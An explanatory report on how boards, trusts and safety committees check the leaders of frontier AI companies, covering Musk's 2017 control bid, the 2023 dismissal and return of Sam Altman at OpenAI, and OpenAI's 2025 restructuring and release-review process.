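# Internal checks on the leaders of frontier AI companies: boards, trusts and councils under competitive pressure

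## What is an internal check on an AI company's leader, and why do these companies have them?

An internal check on a company's leader is a body within the company's own structure that is meant to restrain the chief executive, by refusing to approve a decision or, as a last resort, by firing them. The usual one is the board of directors, which nearly every corporation has. Several frontier AI companies (those that train AI systems among the most capable of their time) have added less common checks. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A trust whose members hold no financial stake elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Other companies have safety committees, or councils that can advise but not vote.

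The idea of an internal check predates the companies' products. In November 2015, shortly before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk, who became its main early donor, with a plan for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a reply to a lawsuit from Musk. How much such a rule restrains anyone depends on who sits on the board, who appointed them and who can remove them.

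### How power runs in a corporation

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, shareholders elect the directors. The directors manage the business or direct those who do, and they normally choose the chief executive and can dismiss them. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* allows the holders of a majority of the shares to remove any director, with or without cause, unless the company has staggered its directors' terms or made certain other arrangements.

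Shareholders cannot bypass the board to appoint officers. In 2015, a Delaware court struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to do so, as summarized in Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015). An owner who wants a new chief executive must first replace the directors, who can then make the appointment. This extra step is not much of an obstacle for someone with most of the votes.

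Voting power need not match investment, however. A company's charter can create several classes of shares and give one class the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can remove without cause. If investors put up 99% of the capital but a tiny class of shares elects three of the five directors, whoever holds that class controls the board. A founder can use this arrangement to stay in charge after selling most of the company, and an overseer without a large financial stake can use it to restrain the founder.

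Directors have a fiduciary duty, which limits how they may use their power. It legally requires them to act loyally and carefully for the people, organization or purpose they serve. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. At MPower Financing, which lends to international students, two directors whom a lender had placed on the board recused themselves from the vote on that lender's rescue offer.

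MPower is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must look for the best price, under a rule called Revlon. MPower had run short of cash and accepted a loan that two existing lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its 2021 funding round. Other shareholders sued. In July 2026 a Delaware judge held, in the first written decision on the point, that Revlon does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the shareholders lost because they challenged only the search for a better deal and never alleged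 that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the students or the public benefit.

Public benefit corporation law lets directors put safety ahead of money but does little to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of its 2026 trial, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). In a private company of that value, shareholders would need about $17 billion worth of shares to sue.

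In a controlled company, a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. MPower's rescue nearly made it a controlled company. The lenders gained the right to name a majority of the board, and they could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85% by converting their debt. MPower's mission stayed in the charter throughout, but the power to interpret it moved to the lenders.

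Two other forms are meant to put that power in safer hands. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and held equity in it worth about $130 billion in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In a purpose trust, trustees pursue a set purpose instead of benefiting named people. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust.

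### Why a leader might need restraining

One reason is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal entrusts a task to an agent who knows more about what is going on and wants somewhat different things. The agent can then pursue their own aims while appearing to do the job. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note on Delaware law, treats directors as agents for the stockholders, who put up the money while others manage it. The chief executive is in turn an agent of the directors. Elections, fiduciary duties and the threat of dismissal are all attempts to make agents act in their principals' interests.

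In an AI company, these checks protect too few people. If a model helps a stranger carry out an attack, or acts in ways its developers cannot control, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares. They have no vote and no shares to sell, and they cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance competing interests. Shareholders may even prefer the risk, since they collect the gains and bear only part of the loss. A chief executive who serves shareholders perfectly could therefore still endanger everyone else. Unless the law protects these outsiders, someone inside the company has to act for them. Morley and colleagues report that when Anthropic set up its trust, its founders believed AI developers did not yet face the kinds of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies.

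The other reason is that even a leader with excellent intentions can be hard to believe. A promise of restraint is easy to make before the temptation to break it arrives, and everyone listening knows this. A founder becomes believable by giving up the power to break the promise, for instance by signing a contract or giving somebody else a veto. Theorists call this credible commitment. It can help a company that wants to recruit cautious researchers or earn governments' trust. A promise alone is less reassuring when the leader stands to gain more by breaking it. If one company reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human ability across subjects, the person in charge might hold more power than any executive has had before, and assurances that person gave years earlier would offer little protection.

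### The fight over who would control OpenAI

OpenAI's founders faced this difficulty in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, so they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it. According to CTV News' *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later lowered his demand, but never below a majority.

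Musk set out his plan for the board in an email of September 13, 2017, which OpenAI has published. He would appoint four directors, and holders of common stock would elect three more, in practice Altman and the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or, more probably, 16. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. The differing figures in the trial coverage match different stages of this plan. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk sought four seats out of seven, while Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports four out of 12.

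A rule in the same email makes the promised dilution of Musk's control look less likely. Beyond the first seven seats, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of the seven could therefore block a newcomer, and Musk would have named four, so his majority could shrink only if his own appointees allowed it. The other founders could have blocked his candidates too, but a deadlock would have left him with four of the seven seats. The email was a rough sketch, in which Musk wrote that he was very tired, and lawyers might have fixed the rule.

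Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual and a resignation would change little. They also admitted that they had not raised the question of control more forcefully earlier because they were thinking about their own equity. They criticized Altman too, writing that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

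Nearly nine years later, both sides told the story to a jury in Oakland, California, in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Musk said it made sense for him to have control at first because he was supplying almost all the money, and that new investors would have diluted that control. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) also reports his view that the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. He pointed to Tesla, his car company, where he began with a majority and now holds around 15%. Tesla is a fair precedent for his ownership shrinking, but weaker evidence that he would have lost control, since he still runs the company.

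Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk, when asked what would happen to control if he died, said something about passing it to his children. Altman also said that, in his years of working with start-ups, leaders rarely gave up power over a company that was doing well, Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman in 2023 and had no obvious reason to flatter him, told the court that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Ortutay and O'Brien write.

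Musk and his co-founders each wanted commitments from the other side that they would not make themselves. After the talks collapsed, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They never agreed. Brockman gave a reason in his November 2017 journal, parts of which OpenAI has published. If they declared themselves committed to the nonprofit and set up a for-profit three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". OpenAI did create a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Brockman's stake in the company is now worth about $30 billion, CTV News reports. Musk therefore had some reason to suspect their motives, but that did not make his own plan safer.

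In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so the court did not settle whose version is right. Musk said he would appeal. The case against his board plan does not depend on the verdict or on his character, because the founders had no way of knowing in 2017 what he would later do with control, and perhaps he did not know either.

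### A five-part test

A body can look formidable in a charter and still restrain nobody. Five questions help to find the weak point.

| Part | Question | How a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the body find out what the leader is doing? | It learns of a risky release from the news. |
| Authority | Can it decide? | It may only advise, and the leader may ignore it. |
| Independence | Does it want to restrain the leader? | Its members owe the leader their jobs or their wealth. |
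| Staying power | Can it withstand retaliation by staff, investors or partners? | It decides, then gives way within days. |
| Entrenchment | Who can amend or abolish it? | The leader can replace its members or rewrite its powers. |

Strength in one part of a check does not make up for weakness in another. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023 and used it, but he returned five days later after employees protested. Making a body impossible to abolish also has a drawback, because nobody can then correct it when its judgment is bad.

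An ordinary start-up might have five directors: two founders (one of them the chief executive), two investors, and an outsider acceptable to both groups. The founders would own most of the common stock, and the investors would elect their two directors through their own class of shares.

This board has middling access to information. It sees what the chief executive's team prepares for it, and its directors have limited reason to investigate further because the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Its authority is ample, since three votes can dismiss the chief executive. Its staying power is doubtful if dismissing a founder would lead the engineers to leave and the company to lose its next round of funding. The investors' directors are entrenched against the founders, who cannot easily remove them because only the investors' class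 can do so without cause. The outside director has similar security only if the charter protects that seat.

Whether directors are independent enough to check a chief executive depends on what the check is for. Directors who represent investors will readily stop a chief executive who wastes the investors' money, but nobody on the board has much reason to object if the chief executive is making investors rich by taking risks with strangers' safety.

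## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, but by the next Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were giving up their seats. The record of the dispute is unusually full because many of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

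### Who sat on the board, and what it could do

At the start of that week, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

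The nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that had taken investors' money. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion but had no vote in choosing the directors. McCauley testified that she had believed the organization was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reports. At the same trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He said the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

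The board had six members, so a majority required four votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote for their own removal, so the outside directors needed Sutskever's vote. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

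That autumn the outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

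Toner's seat was in danger by then. In October she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that Altman reacted by lying to other directors to push her out. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point supported removing her. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the four directors would have lost their majority. This may help to explain why they moved so fast.

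### From Friday to Tuesday

On November 16, the four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving, that Murati would be interim chief executive, and that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job, though Brockman then quit. The board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial backer, learned of the dismissal about a minute before it happened, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

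Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about coming back, and also to Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board, probably on Saturday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call and raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive.

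On Sunday night the board turned Altman down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The same day Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them into a new research subsidiary. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the legal work for the subsidiary took less than 24 hours and that Microsoft estimated the hiring would cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reports.

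On Monday the staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign, appoint new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, 738 of about 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. By the end of the day the count was 747, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologizing for his part in the dismissal.

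Investors could not vote the directors out. Instead, Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back, and venture funds explored legal action, The Irish Times reported. Competitors tried to win over OpenAI's staff and customers. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

On Monday, the three remaining holdouts were still willing to test whether the staff would really quit. They gave way on Tuesday, November 21. Altman got his job back but not his seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chairman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new board promised an independent review. In a message to staff that OpenAI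 published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

Microsoft's influence on this settlement went beyond the job offer. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

The directors doubted that they could believe what Altman told them. Toner had begun to explain the board's reasons in public by May 2024, Fortune reported, and she and McCauley testified about theirs at the trial in April and May 2026. Toner cited a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause, involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley described repeated crises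 that she attributed to Altman's conduct, and said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that directors had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The jury had some reason to treat her testimony with caution, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

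The most specific allegation concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

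Sutskever had included this episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo, but under questioning he showed that he had known little about it. He had believed Murati's account and had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony is decent evidence that Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety procedure, but not that OpenAI released an unreviewed model. Musk's lawyers alleged such a release, and no court has decided whether it happened.

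Murati's account also gave little support to the dismissal itself. She said that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Some people with no particular loyalty to Altman shared that fear. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise all end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

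Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Gold and Delouya report that when Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, and that he called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

### The outside review and the verdict

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion, and its public statement accurately gave its reasons. But it acted hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and it did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilize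 the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman regained his board seat the day the summary was published.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But a finding that Altman had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had just resolved. Outsiders also cannot check the summary against the full report.

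WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The directors complained that they could not trust what Altman told them. They depended on him for much of what they knew about safety, so they could not tell whether they ought to be worried about a product. People often take the finding to mean that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal, but the directors' distrust of Altman affected their ability to judge it.

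The trial did not settle who was right about Altman either, because Musk lost on the time limit. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had missed the three-year deadline. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had also asked for Altman's removal, which the board had attempted, but the court never got as far as considering it.

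### The board on the five-part test

The board was poorly informed. McCauley had faith in the structure only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, and by her account Altman did not. The directors had doubts of their own, but much of their evidence came from two of Altman's subordinates. Sutskever did not speak to the other witnesses named in his memo and, as far as he knew, neither did any other director.

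OpenAI's board had clear authority to remove its chief executive. It needed only four directors' signatures, and the outside lawyers who later reviewed the decision did not dispute the board's power to make it.

The outside directors were independent of Altman in the ordinary sense, since he did not employ them and they held no shares in OpenAI. Sutskever, by contrast, had both a job and equity there. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a different kind of tie when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with personal links to Anthropic's founders. He knew about it only vaguely. The merger talks make the question fair, because a director who is independent of the chief executive can still look partial to a rival, and staff whom the board needs to persuade will notice.

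On paper the board was also well entrenched. Neither the staff nor Microsoft nor the other investors could remove a director, and the legal action that investors were considering would have taken time. In the end nobody removed the directors. They agreed to resign, which is why the staff letter had to demand it of them. (OpenAI has since rebuilt its structure, in a restructuring of October 2025 that Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes.)

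So the board failed because it could not stick to its decision, and signs of this came early. In texts on Sunday night, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure. When she told Microsoft's chief technology officer on Monday that the board was close to resigning, he asked whether it was for real this time.

### A bargaining example

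Directors can hold out against a walkout only if they prefer what would be left of the company to keeping the executive. If they don't, and everyone knows it, their decision to remove the executive will not last. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the directors score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves the nonprofit's mission.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Staff stay and work for a new chief executive | 80 |
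| Staff quit and scatter among many employers | 50 |
| Altman returns | 40 |
| Staff quit and follow Altman to Microsoft | 10 |

Without Microsoft's offer, the staff threaten to quit but have nowhere to go together. Even if the directors are certain that everyone will leave, they should hold firm, because their payoff from doing so (50) is higher than their payoff from giving in (40).

The offer reduces the value of a walkout to 10, since the same people would be doing the same work for the same leader with no nonprofit above them. If the directors put the probability of a walkout at *p*, holding firm is worth 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 70*p*. This is more than the 40 from giving in only when *p* is below 4/7, about 57%. The board should therefore hold firm if *p* is 30%, when doing so is worth 59, and give in if *p* is 90%, when holding firm is worth 17.

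Microsoft's offer thus weakened the board's position by making a walkout both worse for the mission and more likely. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that it made the employees' threat to leave en masse significantly more credible.

The example also helps explain a remark that outraged the staff. During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. In the table's terms, she was ranking a scattered company above Altman's return. That position is coherent for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than preserve a business, and a board that can never take it has no defense against a walkout. But Sutskever thought at the time that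 destroying the company was "definitely" not consistent with the mission, and it is hard for a board to sustain a threat that one of its four directors does not believe in. In any case, the company was no longer going to scatter.

Although the directors gave in, they got Altman to accept an investigation and return without a board seat. He called Microsoft a refuge in case he and his colleagues could not achieve their "primary goal", so he too preferred a deal. Even if he would rather have returned unconditionally, he had reason to accept the conditions as long as he preferred them to moving to Microsoft. His exclusion from the board lasted less than four months.

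### Which explanation fits best?

The directors' case may have been too weak. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on one colleague, and he had not verified its claims that earlier employers had pushed out both Altman and Brockman. WilmerHale did not think the conduct required dismissal. But Murati later repeated the central allegations under oath, and the directors' distrust came from years of dealing with Altman as well as from the memo. A stronger case might have kept Shear's support, since he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. It is less clear that it would have kept the staff's support.

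There is good evidence for the usual explanation, that the board prepared and communicated poorly. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But this doesn't explain why the people who knew the most also changed sides. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, and Sutskever had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. Better communication might have had more effect on the hundreds of employees who knew nothing, if it had reached them before their signatures made collapse look likely to everyone else. But longer preparation would also have raised the risk that Altman found out, and Sutskever thought the attempt would fail if he did.

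The board was also hurt by naming Murati as successor without securing her support for the decision. According to Toner, Murati would serve only if the board could make the dismissal look legitimate, and did not realize that she could do that herself by telling her staff what she had told the directors. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Under a rule like Germany's, which lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, the board would have discovered the problem before Friday. But a willing successor was not enough, since Shear took the job and lasted two days.

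The role of money is harder to assess. If Microsoft's estimate of nearly $25 billion covered all 770 employees, it averaged roughly $32 million each, so the staff had a great deal to lose if OpenAI fell apart. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity, though his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. Because 97% of employees signed, there are too few non-signers to test whether people with larger holdings were more likely to sign. Equity could explain why so many people wanted to keep the company whole, but it cannot by itself explain why the directors gave in, since three of them had none.

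Dependence on Microsoft better explains why the directors gave in. They had stood up to investors and executives all weekend, but between Sunday and Tuesday nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Toner has an interest in blaming Microsoft, since the alternative is to blame the board's own planning. Campbell, who had no such interest, worked on safety, the cause the directors were supposed to protect. She signed the letter because she thought that if the directors won, all the staff would go to Microsoft.

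## What can OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee stop now?

OpenAI's nonprofit can replace every director of the company that runs the business, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. The nonprofit kept both powers in the October 2025 restructuring, although OpenAI's first plan would have ended them. The nonprofit's board now has more explicit authority over safety than it had in 2023, but nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

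### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

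OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. An attorney general supervises charities on behalf of the people they exist to help, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan got out, and she worked with Rob Bonta of California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted the safety mission to come before investors' financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control, get fair financial terms and have access to the technology. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

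In May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). Not For Private Gain objected that the new corporation's directors would still have no duty to put the mission ahead of investors. The attorneys general also won a partial concession on this point, and they let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI had accepted 20 conditions. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new OpenAI Group after the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

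### What the California memorandum requires

Most of the conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under clause 2, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through special Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

Under the company's charter, as Not For Private Gain points out, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also dismiss a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor removal. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation, because the other shareholders hold only 47%.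 The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so shareholders who removed a director they found too cautious could not install one they preferred.

Clause 8, the most unusual, requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, rather than balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as directors usually do. If a model would earn billions but might help criminals shut down hospitals, the directors may not take the earnings into account.

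OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which leaves a lot of room for argument. A director who wants to release a risky model could sincerely say that a delay would hand the lead to a more careless competitor. Clause 8 rules out profit as a reason, but not other reasons that support the same decision. Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when their mission does not explicitly mention it. Clause 8 partly addresses this concern because it names safety and security, but OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it thinks those words cover.

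Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a Foundation committee that oversees safety in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

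OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when the committee is busy or badly informed, because its silence would block a release under the first rule and allow it under the second.

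The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information the directors receive. This access is only as useful as what management tells the directors, and the 2023 board complained about what management told it. Clause 13 gives the nonprofit another way to get information by requiring the company to supply, free of charge, the staff, models and research the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

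A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this standard.

The memorandum also makes the structure harder to dismantle. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company or its main assets, and most new shares that carry a vote for directors. Before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

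### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in everything OpenAI did. It now comes first only on safety and security, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where mission and profit may conflict, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept AGI off the market, but those rights now include it.

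OpenAI also abolished the cap on investors' profits, and everything above that cap had belonged to the nonprofit. To use invented numbers, suppose an investor put in $1 billion under a cap of ten times that amount, and the stake returned $50 billion. Under the cap, the investor would have kept $10 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $40 billion, but now the investor keeps all of it.

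In exchange, the nonprofit's share of the equity rose from a reported 2% or so in 2023 to 26%. The nonprofit probably gains if OpenAI does fairly well, and loses if OpenAI becomes so profitable that the caps would have applied to most of the money. Outsiders can't work out how profitable OpenAI would have to be for the nonprofit to lose, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which put the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to around $5 trillion, leaving aside any new shares. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution. The 26% stake does the same. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*,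 presents this as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to spend on charity if the company succeeds, beginning with $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Clause 8 forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, in a safety decision, but the directors will still know that halting an important model could leave the charity they run with less money.

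### How OpenAI decides on a release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that it expects to be good at finding security flaws. The April 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out what should happen next. Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of employees from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could create a new kind of threat.

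If the model reaches the High threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, what safeguards they plan, how well these work and how much risk would remain. The group can then ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

The group cannot block anything itself. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

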